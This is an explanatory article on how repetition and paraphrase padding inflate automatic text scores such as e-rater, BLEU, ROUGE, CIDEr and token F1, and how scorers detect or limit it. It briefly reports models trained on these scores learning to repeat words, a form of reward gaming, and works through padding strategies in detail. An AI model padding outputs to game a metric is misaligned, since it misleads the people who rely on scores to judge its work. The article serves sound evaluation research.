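# Padding by repetition: how saying the same thing twice raises evaluation scores, and how to detect it

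## What is padding by repetition, and why would a score reward it?

Padding by repetition is the addition of content that restates what a text already says, either verbatim or in paraphrase. It tells the reader nothing new, but it raises many of the automatic scores that researchers use to grade machine-written text, so a worse summary or answer can score higher than a better one. The problem is older than today's language models. Some well-documented early cases come from the automated scoring of essays written by people.

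### Repeated paragraphs in essay scoring

An automated essay scorer measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them into a predicted grade. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, developed one called e-rater. Before ETS began using it on GRE essays in 2008, Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to trick it (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001).

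Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, wrote 63 essays for the study. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it detected, and asked each writer for essays that would score higher than they deserved and essays that would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was trying to do, then graded the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

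It was much easier to trick e-rater into scoring an essay too high than too low. According to the researchers' own summary, included in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014), the writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to score too high, but only 10 of the 24 they expected it to score too low. E-rater scored eight of those 26 essays at least two points above the human grade.

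The two strategies that produced the widest gaps between e-rater's scores and those of human readers both used repetition. One was to repeat a set of paragraphs word for word several times. The other was to repeat a single paragraph with its first sentence slightly reworded, a few key words swapped and the remaining sentences reordered. The National Council of Teachers of English notes in the bibliography to its 2013 position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, that some essays that repeated whole paragraphs received a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers.

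These writers knew how the system was designed and were trying to break it, so the study doesn't show how often real candidates padded their essays. It does show that a system can agree well with human readers on ordinary essays and much less well on essays written to trick it. In a companion study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, which Wendler and Bridgeman also summarise, e-rater's scores were within one point of the human readers' scores 93% of the time. On the trick essays that figure was 65%, while the human readers were still within a point of each other 92% of the time.

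Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) explain in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that automated scorers rely on measurable features that approximate what a human grader would consider, instead of reading as people do. Length is one such feature, because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, and scoring models often reflect this link. Repeating a well-written paragraph can therefore raise the score, because it makes the essay longer while the grammar stays correct and the vocabulary stays as advanced as before.

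FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports a cruder case from Virginia, where a pupil tested his school's new ETS scoring program. Asked to describe his school, he wrote "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" eight times in his first paragraph, then added seven identical paragraphs. The program gave the essay a 4, its highest mark. His mother then pasted in the opening of a Stephen King story, which was off-topic, and it earned a 3. When she pasted the same passage twice, it earned a 4.

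FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, and the mother was a leading critic of Virginia's testing, so this anecdote comes from interested parties. The Stephen King comparison is still informative, because only the number of copies changed between the two submissions.

In response to the 2001 findings, ETS made later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and pass them to human raters without an e-rater score. This doesn't change how the formula scores repetition, so how well it works depends on the flag. E-rater has several flags, for problems such as off-topic or overly repetitious writing. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and human raters would score differently. The GRE also bases the final grade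 on human ratings alone and uses e-rater only to trigger a second human reading when e-rater's score differs from the first reader's.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites more recent work in which repeated text still inflated the scores of newer systems built on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

### The proxy and the goal

Goodhart's law, as usually stated, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart's remarks on monetary policy and the general wording to Strathern. In padding by repetition, the measure is the score, and the goal is a text that gives its reader more true and relevant information.

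The law covers several kinds of failure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four types identified by Manheim and Garrabrant, two of which fit the essay cases. In the causal type, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy may not improve the goal. Essay length and quality are related in this way. Skilled writers produce longer essays, but pasting in a paragraph doesn't make a writer more skilled. In the adversarial type, someone tries to game the proxy, as the e-rater volunteers did.

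The damage from padding also varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. A superfluous sentence at the end of a good answer is close to useless, but repeating a sentence 64 times instead of describing a school is harmful.

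### A small example

Scores for machine-written text often compare the text being scored, called the candidate, with a reference that a person wrote for the same task. Suppose the reference is "the ferry sank near Oslo" and the candidate is "the ferry sank off Bergen".

Many scores count matching n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The candidate contains four 2-grams, and two of them ("the ferry" and "ferry sank") also occur in the reference. With single words the arithmetic is simpler:

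- Precision is the share of the output that is right. Three of the candidate's five words occur in the reference, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6.
- Recall is the share of the target that the output covers. The candidate contains three of the reference's five words, so recall is also 0.6.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Here it is 0.6 as well. When precision and recall differ, F1 lies closer to the lower one.

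If the candidate repeats its first three words, it becomes "the ferry sank off Bergen the ferry sank". The repetition adds no information, and the place is still wrong. Whether it raises the score depends on how the scorer counts repeated words. If the scorer counts every matching word, six of the eight words are right, so precision rises to 0.75, recall stays at 0.6, and F1 rises to 0.67. If the scorer credits each word of the reference only once, three of the eight words count, so precision falls to 0.375 and F1 to 0.46.

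### Three ways a score can pay for a copy

**A summed score rises with every copy that earns credit.** If a teacher gives one mark for each correct statement and never checks for repeats, ten copies of one correct statement earn ten marks. If each copy earns credit c, then k copies add kc to the total, and only a length limit caps the gain. Deducting marks for errors doesn't prevent this, because a pupil who loses four marks for four mistakes can regain them by writing one correct statement four more times. A formula that gives positive weight to an essay's length has much the same flaw, since each added word raises the total.

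**An average pays when the copied item scores above the current average.** Dividing by the number of items looks like a cure, because a longer text no longer wins merely by being longer. It is only a partial one. Let a text have n items (words, sentences or separate statements) with mean credit m, and add k copies of an item that earns credit c. The new average is

(nm + kc)/(n + k).

Subtracting the old average m from the new one leaves k(c − m)/(n + k). Since k and n + k are both positive, the average rises when c is greater than m, stays the same when they are equal, and falls when c is smaller. In the ferry example, adding three copied words with a credit of 1 to five words with a mean credit of 0.6 raises the average to (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75.

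If a text is scored by the share of its statements that are true, one with ten statements, six of them true, scores 0.6. Adding ten copies of one true statement raises the score to 16/20, or 0.8, and adding thirty raises it to 36/40, or 0.9, though all four false statements are still there. In general, if a text has n statements with an average score of m, adding copies of a statement with a higher score c moves the average toward c but never past it. Reaching a target t between m and c takes n(t − m)/(c − t) copies, so each equal gain takes more copies than the last. In this example, going from 0.6 to 0.9 takes thirty copies, and going from 0.9 to 0.95 takes another forty.

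The formula also implies that texts full of errors gain the most from copies, provided they contain at least one item that earns full credit. A text with no errors gains nothing, because its average is already as high as possible. Padding under an average therefore narrows the gap between bad texts and good ones that the score is supposed to reveal.

The calculation assumes that a copy earns the same credit as the original. This is false for verbatim copies if the scorer removes duplicates before averaging. It is false for paraphrases only if the scorer also identifies them as duplicates.

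**A coverage score does not penalize extra length.** Recall, the standard example, measures how many of the target's items appear anywhere in the output. Repeating a sentence verbatim does not raise recall, because the matched items already count and the unmatched ones still won't match, but a paraphrase gives the scorer another chance to find a match.

Suppose the reference is again "the ferry sank near Oslo" and the candidate is "the ferry went down near Oslo". The candidate is correct, but its word recall is only 4/5 because "sank" is missing. Adding "it sank" raises recall to 5/5 but adds no information. Even F1, which penalizes extra words through precision, rises from 0.73 to 0.77.

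If each phrasing had an independent chance p of matching, at least one of j phrasings would match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^j. If p is one half, a single phrasing matches 50% of the time, and at least one of three matches 87.5% of the time. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so the true gain is usually smaller.

This case is less clear-cut than the other two. The first candidate deserved full marks, and its restatement made up for the scorer's failure to match "went down" with "sank". But the reader has to read extra words that add no information, and a rival candidate that gave the same information once, in words the scorer could not match, would unfairly lose. Offering several different answers ("near Oslo, or perhaps near Bergen") can also exploit a coverage score, but this is hedging rather than repetition because each answer adds content.

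### Gaming, training and loops

The simplest reason for text to repeat itself is deliberate gaming. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) lists duplication and repetition among the common techniques for fooling essay scorers. The paper, from the testing company Pearson, focuses on a related trick, memorised essays with gaps for the topic. Each time Pearson released an updated detector, detection rates jumped, then fell as word spread and test takers moved to new templates.

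A model can also learn to repeat itself if its training rewards high-scoring outputs and repetitive outputs happen to score well. The developers don't have to intend this, and neither does the model, in any ordinary sense.

Some repetition is a malfunction. A weak language model can get stuck repeating the same sentence until it reaches its length limit, and this can change the score just as deliberate repetition does. When the score is an average, repeating a correct sentence raises the score of a mediocre text, and repeating a wrong one lowers it.

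A scorer given only the text produces the same score in all three cases. Heavy repetition doesn't prove bad faith, or even bad writing. NCTE lists effective repetition among the qualities of good prose that computers fail to recognise. Finding out why a text repeats itself takes evidence from outside the text, such as how the model was trained, what instructions it received, or whether the repetition disappears when the score no longer rewards it.

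## When does repetition raise word-overlap scores for summaries and captions?

BLEU, a machine translation score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002, has had a defence against verbatim repetition from the start. Its designers illustrated the problem with the reference "The cat is on the mat" and a candidate consisting of "the" written seven times. Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its plain precision is a perfect 7/7, even though the translation is useless.

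### Clipping and the brevity penalty

BLEU's remedy is clipping, which means crediting a repeated n-gram no more often than it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so only two of the seven copies count and precision drops to 2/7. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, give the rule as a formula, which for a single reference comes to

clipped precision = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ (count in candidate),

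where both sums run over the different n-grams in the candidate. With several references, the cap for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

Clipping does nothing about outputs that are too short. The one-word candidate "the" has a clipped precision of 1/1. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and otherwise

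e^(1 − r/c),

where c is the candidate's length and r the reference's. For "the" against a six-word reference, this is e^(−5), or about 0.007. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, compares the penalty to "a cheating detector". The full BLEU score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the clipped precisions, usually for n-grams of one to four words.

Clipping limits the credit for repeated words, and the brevity penalty lowers the scores of short candidates, but padding a short candidate can still raise its BLEU score. With BLEU on single words, a candidate of length c that has M matches and is shorter than the reference, of length r, scores (M/c) × e^(1 − r/c). Adding a word that earns no credit lowers the first factor and raises the second. The derivative of the score's logarithm with respect to c is (r − c)/c², which is positive as long as c is below r, so adding such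 words keeps raising the score until the candidate is as long as the reference.

In the cat example, the candidate "the cat" scores 0.14 because it has perfect precision but a severe brevity penalty. The candidate "the cat the cat the cat" scores 0.50, although clipping credits only three of its six words. If the score also averages in two-word matches, it rises less, from 0.14 to 0.32. With the usual matches of up to four words, both candidates score zero. A longer text that already has some four-word matches can still gain from filler if it is well short of the reference length.

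Chen and colleagues describe a version that totals the lengths over the whole test set. Extra words in one output can then make up for missing words in another, and a system whose outputs are long enough overall gains nothing from more padding.

### ROUGE and a second way of saying it

Summarisation researchers mostly use ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, modelled partly on BLEU. ROUGE-N is an n-gram recall:

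ROUGE-N recall = matched n-grams / n-grams in the reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. For each n-gram, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the candidate and the reference, so ROUGE clips too. Precision uses the same clipped matches. If M is the total number of matches, c the number of n-grams in the candidate and r the number in the reference, F1 simplifies to 2M/(c + r).

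Suppose the reference is "the company cut 200 jobs". The table gives ROUGE-1 for four candidates.

| Candidate | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the firm laid off 200 staff" | 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| The same sentence twice | 12 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| The same sentence, then "200 jobs were cut at the company" | 13 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| "200 jobs were cut at the company" alone | 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

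The verbatim copy doesn't raise recall, because "the" and "200" were already counted in the first sentence. It also halves precision, so F1 falls. The paraphrase adds no new fact either, but it contains "company", "cut" and "jobs", which the first sentence lacked, so recall rises from 2/5 to 5/5 and F1 from 0.36 to 0.56. Clipping can't prevent this, because it compares words and these words are new. ROUGE-2 also rises, from 0 to 0.25.

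Adding a words that bring b new matches raises F1 if b/a is greater than M/(c + r), which is half the current F1. In the example, three of the seven added words are new matches, a share of 0.43, which is above the threshold of 0.18. A summary with an F1 of 0.4 gains from any addition in which more than one word in five is a new match. The threshold is lowest for low-scoring summaries, just as texts full of errors gain most from added copies when the score is an average.

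In the last row of the table, the second sentence alone scores 0.83, well above the padded version, so a writer who knew the reference's wording would use only that sentence. Padding helps only because the writer doesn't know the wording and can hedge by stating the same facts in two ways.

How well repetition works as a hedge depends on which score is used. Suppose the reference could equally well have been "the firm laid off 200 staff". The first sentence alone would then score an F1 of 0.36 or 1.00, depending on the reference, and the two sentences together would score 0.56 or 0.63. The padded version has a better worst case but a lower average, 0.59 against 0.68. Recall alone does not penalize the repetition, so the padded version gets full marks with either reference.

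Using several references weakens the incentive to repeat. Lin scores the candidate against each reference and keeps the best result. If both wordings were among the references, the first sentence would already score perfectly, and adding the paraphrase could only lower the F1.

### High scores for bad summaries

ROUGE mainly measured recall in its early years. ROUGE-N was a pure recall score, and Lin notes that the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large summarisation evaluation sponsored by the American standards agency NIST, weighted ROUGE's F-measures so heavily towards recall that precision had no effect. An extra word never lowers such a score, so only a length cap limits padding.

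Jonas Sjöbergh showed in a 2007 paper, *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool*, that a program could get high ROUGE scores with summaries that human readers would not consider good. The program selected words greedily, making the best choice at each step without looking ahead.

Clipping does little to stop filler made of common words from raising the score. A reference summary may contain "the" and "of" several times, and a candidate summary can repeat them just as often and get credit each time. Sjöbergh's result is best read as evidence about filler that matches the reference, including repetition.

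Practice has since changed, and *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) describes F1 on full-length summaries as the standard, although many authors still call ROUGE "recall-oriented". Length still affects F1. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) compares a new system for writing survey papers with an earlier one, SurveyForge. The new system wrote longer surveys and had higher ROUGE-1 recall (0.448 against 0.419) and ROUGE-2 recall (0.125 against 0.115). Precision was statistically indistinguishable, so F1 rose.

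The researchers then checked whether the surveys that had grown most in length had also gained most in F1. The correlation was 0.674 for ROUGE-1 and 0.394 for ROUGE-2. They conclude that length contributed to the gains but was not the only factor, and they take the steady precision as a sign that the extra text was on topic.

A longer survey may well cover more, but ROUGE-1 precision is poor evidence against padding in documents of this size. A reference of thousands of words contains its topic's main terms dozens of times, so the clipping cap on each term is high and a candidate can restate the same point often before reaching it. Word pairs recur less, which may be part of why ROUGE-2 tracked length less closely.

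### Repeated words in image captions

Image captions are short, and a caption dataset may include several references for each image. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduced a score designed to measure how close a caption comes to what most people write about the image. The score weights each n-gram by its frequency in the caption times its rarity across the dataset. Rarity here is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the n-gram. An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image therefore has a weight of zero.

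Each caption becomes a list of weights, written g(c) for the candidate and g(s) for a reference. CIDEr compares the lists by their cosine,

g(c) · g(s) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s)‖),

which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share nothing. It averages this over the references and then over n-grams of one to four words.

The cosine depends on the proportions of words and ignores overall length, so repetition could raise it. For example, the reference might be "a dog on the grass" and the candidate "a dog on the sofa". If only "dog", "grass" and "sofa" carry weight, and they weigh the same, the cosine on single words is 0.50. It rises to 0.63 if the candidate has "dog" twice and 0.67 if it has "dog" three times. Each copy makes the wrong word a smaller part of the caption, just as repetition dilutes errors in an average. However many times "dog" is repeated, the cosine in this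 example stays below 0.71.

A captioning system can exploit this by repeating whichever words it is surest of. Vedantam and colleagues reported that basic CIDEr did sometimes give higher scores to long sentences that repeated such high-confidence words, though they gave no figure for how often. They proposed a modified score, CIDEr-D:

CIDEr-D_n = (10/m) × Σ_j exp(−(l_c − l_j)² / 2σ²) × [min(g(c), g(s_j)) · g(s_j)] / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s_j)‖).

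Here m is the number of references, l_c and l_j are the lengths of the candidate and reference j, and σ is 6. The final score is again the average over n-grams of one to four words. The factor of 10 only changes the scale.

The exponential is a Gaussian length penalty, which lowers the score of any caption much longer or shorter than the reference. Vedantam and colleagues saw that a system could avoid the penalty by repeating words it was confident about until the caption reached the right length, so they also added clipping. The "min" in the numerator stops extra copies from adding to the score, while the denominator still includes them. In the dog example, the second "dog" now lowers the single-word similarity from 0.50 to 0.32, and the third lowers it to 0.22. CIDEr-D also drops stemming, the step that reduces "fishes" and "fishing" to "fish", so captions have to use the right form of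 each word.

CIDEr-D's rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the original CIDEr, so the safeguards changed little for ordinary captions, where nobody was gaming the score. This isn't evidence that the safeguards work, which would require scoring captions that do exploit the metric.

*CIDEr-R* (Oliveira dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) found that the length penalty could itself cause repetition. The penalty depends on the absolute difference in length, so a caption 6 words off keeps 61% of its score, one 12 words off keeps 14%, and one 18 words off keeps 1%. This does little harm in MS COCO, the dataset behind the most widely used captioning benchmark, where captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. The paper used #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions that Instagram users wrote for people with visual impairments. These average 37.8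 words with a standard deviation of 26.8, and each image has only one description.

When a good 20-word caption is scored against a 38-word reference, the length penalty leaves it with about 1% of its score. Adding 18 filler words removes the penalty, which alone would multiply the score by about 90. The filler earns no credit because of clipping, and it also lowers the cosine. If the caption's words all differ and weigh the same, adding 18 copies of one of them cuts the cosine by a factor of about four, so the score still rises more than twentyfold. BLEU's brevity penalty creates the same tradeoff on a smaller scale.

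Models trained to maximise CIDEr-D on this dataset learned to repeat words. One caption for an aerial photograph contained "aérea" (aerial) three times in a row and "casas" (houses) six times in total.

Their replacement, CIDEr-R, changes both parts of the trade. Its length penalty is

exp(−(l_c − l_s)² / l_s²),

where l_s is the length of the reference, so longer references tolerate larger differences. It also has a separate repetition penalty. Each different word in the candidate gets a factor. If the word also occurs in the reference, the factor is 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference between its counts in the two captions. If it doesn't, the factor is 1 divided by its count in the candidate. The penalty is the product of these factors raised to the power 1/l_c. CIDEr-R multiplies the clipped cosine by the repetition penalty to the power 0.8 and the length penalty to the power 0.2, weights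 that the researchers chose by random search.

In the 38-word example, most of the improvement comes from the gentler length penalty. The 20-word caption now keeps 96% of its score, so padding it to 38 words could raise the score by at most 4%, while the cosine would still fall by a factor of four. The repetition penalty for using one word 19 times instead of once lowers the score by only another 6%. That penalty also counts exact words, so it doesn't apply to a caption that repeats its content in synonyms.

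The researchers wrote a few captions by hand to test the scores for weaknesses. For a picture of a cow, a dog and birds, they compared five correct captions with a jumble that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on cat". CIDEr-D gave the jumble 201.1 and the best of the correct captions 54.7. Its length penalty explains much of the gap. The jumble has 21 words and the reference 22, so the jumble keeps 99% of its score. None of the correct captions has more than 12 words, and each loses at least three quarters of its score. CIDEr-R gave the jumble 129.6 and ranked only two of the five correct captions above it.

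Across these 15 hand-made comparisons, CIDEr-D scored the correct caption higher than the wrong one once, and CIDEr-R four times. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in captions, scored the correct one higher 11 times. The researchers picked these cases to expose faults, and many of the failures had nothing to do with repetition. In one group, the wrong caption was the reference with "girl" changed to "dog".

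CIDEr-R was not clearly better than CIDEr-D on ordinary captions. The two agreed with human preferences about as often on a standard test set, though CIDEr-R was 1.2 points ahead when comparing two machine-written captions against a single reference. On the full MS COCO dataset, models trained on CIDEr-R had slightly lower SPICE scores than models trained on CIDEr-D (20.3 against 21.1). When the researchers kept only one reference per image and made caption lengths more varied, the models trained on CIDEr-R scored higher (23.5 against 22.7).

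### Which versions are in use, and does the software compute them?

ROUGE is still the usual score for summaries. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of summarisation papers from recent computational linguistics conferences. BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations instead of their spelling, came next with 44%. *References Matter* itself reports F1 for ROUGE. *STRUCTSURVEY* reports precision, recall and F1 for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, so readers can see whether a gain came from recall alone.

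It is still hard to tell how often each ROUGE variant is used. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of evaluation practice from 2020 to 2025, counted ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L together as "ROUGE".

Captioning papers have a similar naming problem. The MS COCO evaluation server adopted CIDEr-D in 2015, so its "CIDEr" scores are CIDEr-D scores, with clipping and the length penalty. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) still lists CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and SPICE among the most popular caption metrics, and notes that their scores often correlate weakly with human judgment. *VELA* (2025) mentions CIDEr-R as an extension of the standard set but considers these metrics unsuitable for long captions, where a fixed length penalty is most harmful.

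Scoring software often departs from the formulas assumed above. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 35% cited a software package. Of those citations, 76% were to packages with scoring errors. He also tested 17 packages against Lin's original program on about 13,000 news summaries. Only one reproduced all of that program's scores, and it came bundled with a faulty package of the same name.

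The errors can be much larger than the differences between competing models. The five leading models on this news dataset differed by an average of 0.5 points in ROUGE-1. Turning on stemming added 1.7 points, and reporting recall instead of F1 added 10.9. Grusky took a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences and scored it with a faulty package and carefully chosen settings. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.3 to 73.9, while the best real system in his comparison scored 47.8.

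One of these errors makes it slightly easier to raise a score by padding. The package most often used for captions computes ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and gives recall extra weight by setting a parameter, β, to 1.2. Chen and colleagues describe this as the usual setting. Grusky traced it through the code's history to a mix-up between two options of the original program, one of which belonged to a different score. Added words raise an F-measure when the fraction of them that are new matches exceeds the current score divided by 1 + β². This threshold is 50% of the current score when β is 1 and 41% when β is 1.2.

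Faults of this kind persisted after Grusky's review. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that widely used code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the n-gram (two words for ROUGE-2, four for BLEU). Many correct answers to factual questions are that short.

The job-cuts example is a quick check of how a ROUGE package treats verbatim copies. The correct ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.36 for "the firm laid off 200 staff" and 0.24 for the same sentence twice. A second score of 0.47 means the package isn't clipping repeated matches, while 0.36 means it counts each distinct word only once and so doesn't penalize verbatim copies.

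## Can repetition raise scores in question answering?

Many questions in test datasets have answers of only a few words. The usual score for such answers is token F1, which compares the words of the output with those of a gold answer, one that the dataset's makers accept as correct. Scoring scripts typically ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles.

### Short answers and repeated words

If the gold answer is "Barack Obama" and the output is "Barack Obama Barack Obama", the F1 score depends on how the scorer treats repeated words. If it counts each repeat, two of the output's four words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If it treats each text as a set of different words, the output contains the same two words as the gold answer and F1 is 1.0. In general, k copies of a correct answer score 2/(k + 1) under the first rule and 1.0 under the second.

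Copying doesn't raise the score under either rule, even when the copied word is the correct half of a wrong answer. "Barack Smith" scores 0.5, and "Barack Smith Barack" scores 0.4 with counts and 0.5 with sets.

SQuAD is a widely used dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* clips repeated words, as ROUGE does, so a word earns credit at most as many times as it appears in the reference answer. Naver's copy of the script for the earlier version, *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, does the same.

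DROP's questions often require arithmetic on the facts in a paragraph. Its scoring software compares sets of words, so it ignores repeated words. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *DROP* (2019), can be misread on this point because it describes an F1 over a "bag-of-words", based on SQuAD's, and a bag of words normally keeps the counts. The software gives "David Thomas" 0.8 against the gold answer "Thomas David Arquette", whether that name appears in the gold answer once or four times. With counts, the score against four copies would be 0.29.

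TAT-QA, a dataset about financial reports, inherited this rule. Its script, *tatqa_metric.py*, describes its main function in the same words as the DROP scorer in AllenNLP, a language-processing library. The script also stores answers as sets, so "Barack Obama Barack Obama" would get an F1 of 1.0. If the gold answer is a count or the result of a calculation, the script uses exact match instead of F1. Exact match requires the whole answer to be identical, so a repeated number scores zero.

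Some questions have several answers, which the system returns as a list. DROP pairs the listed items one-to-one with the gold items and averages F1 over the items. If the system lists "Barack Obama" twice as separate items, the second copy has no gold item to match and the average drops to 0.5, although the same four words in a single item would score 1.0. TAT-QA's script contains a similar matching function, but joins all the listed items into one string before calling it. The function therefore never has more than one item to pair, and duplicates don't lower F1.

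Some scripts that measure something other than token F1 also use sets. The *Official evaluation script for CUAD dataset*, a collection of legal contracts, divides the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. HotpotQA asks systems to name the sentences that support an answer, and a copy of its script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, removes duplicates from that list before scoring.

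Using sets has a small drawback of its own, because some correct answers contain repeated words. If the gold answer is the band "Duran Duran", the output "Duran" scores 1 under a rule that compares sets of words, but 0.67 under SQuAD's rule.

Adding a paraphrase can raise token F1 under either rule. If the gold answer is "United States", the output "America" scores 0, and "America, the United States" scores 0.8. SQuAD, like ROUGE, reduces this incentive by keeping the best score over several gold answers. Exact match gives the longer output a score of 0.

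### Containment and lenient judges

Token F1 works poorly when a system answers in sentences. If the gold answer is "yes", the output "Yes, the authors tested it" scores 0.4, because the metric drops "the" and three of the remaining four words don't match. A common alternative is containment, which gives 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the output and 0 if it doesn't.

Under containment, one occurrence of the expected answer earns full marks, so verbatim copies add nothing. Extra length isn't penalized either, so a correct name in a page of text scores the same as the name alone. A writer unsure of the expected wording can therefore keep rephrasing the answer until one version matches. If the expected answer is "United States", for example, "America, the United States" gets full marks, while "America" alone gets none.

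The same lenient check also accepts outputs without repetition. If the gold answer is "Barack Obama", it accepts "It was not Barack Obama" and "Barack Obama or George Bush". If the software searches for characters instead of whole words, it also finds the answer "4" in "1947". The small Python library llmp accepts an output that contains the gold answer or is contained in it, so "Obama" alone would also pass.

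Recent studies often report both token F1 and the verdict of an AI judge, a language model that grades the answer. *Memory-R2* (2026), which trains AI agents to use a long-term memory, has GPT-4o mini mark each answer correct or wrong. The judge's instructions are to be lenient when an answer is more verbose than the gold one. A judge that follows them treats length much as containment does, but it can also recognise a paraphrase or a negation.

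*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of metric matters. It compares giving a model a whole long document with giving it only retrieved passages, and scores the answers with both token F1 and a GPT-5 judge. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 and is told to be lenient about elaboration but strict about content. Its scores were higher than F1 throughout, but both measures ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. On answerable questions, the gap between whole documents and retrieved passages was larger under the judge, because F1 had penalised Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for adding explanations to yes-or-no answers.

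F1 penalizes an answer for including an explanation, which is hard to defend because the explanation may help the reader. But F1 penalizes useless restatement in the same way, and a scorer told to ignore verbosity may penalize neither.

### ROUGE-L and word order

For answers of a paragraph or more, researchers long relied on ROUGE-L. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the output m words and the reference n words, precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and

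F1 = 2L/(m + n).

Requiring shared words to appear in the same order lets verbatim repetition raise the score, even though it looks stricter than just counting them. Take the question "why are boats painted white" and the human answer "white paint reflects heat so boats are kept cool". They share three words, which appear in the order "are, boats, white" in the question and "white, boats, are" in the answer. An output that copies the question once can therefore match only one of them in order.

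With two copies, "white" can match in the first and "boats" in the second. With three, "are" can also match in the third. A fourth copy matches nothing new and only adds length. The table compares this with ROUGE-1, which ignores order.

| Copies of the question | Words | L | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
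| 4 | 20 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All three matching words count toward ROUGE-1 in the first copy, so every later copy lowers it. ROUGE-L rises until there are enough copies to match all the words that couldn't be matched before because of their order, and from then on the two scores are equal. If the scorer also reduces "painted" and "paint" to the same stem, a fourth word matches, and the fourth copy raises ROUGE-L again, to 0.28.

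As with ROUGE-1, adding words raises F1 if the fraction of them that are new matches is more than half the current score. This is easier with long references. Against a 100-word reference, adding a second copy of the five-word question increases m + n from 105 to 110, so if L goes from 1 to 2, the score nearly doubles. A long reference also repeats common words such as "the" and "are", so later copies have more to match.

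### The copied question on ELI5

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tried repetition on ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their system had topped the public leaderboard, and they wanted to know what its score meant. Their baselines included the question copied five times and an answer to a random question from the training set.

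The table compares these with two earlier systems, RAG and BART + DPR, which retrieve documents and then write an answer. All scores are out of 100. The benchmark compares each output with every human answer to the question, about 12 on average, and keeps the best result.

| Output | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test | Word F1, validation | Word F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
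| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| New system | 24.4 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 22.9 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – | 26.7 | – |

On the validation questions, the copied question beat both RAG and BART + DPR on ROUGE-L without answering anything. On the test questions, it beat RAG and came half a point behind BART + DPR. It did worse on word F1, with the lowest validation score in the table. This fits the boats example, in which copies raise only the score that depends on order. Word F1 was not a good measure either, since a random answer to a different question beat RAG on it.

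These figures don't show how much of the 20.0 came from repetition, because Krishna and colleagues report only the five-copy version. Even a single copy would match something, since a question contains the main terms of its topic.

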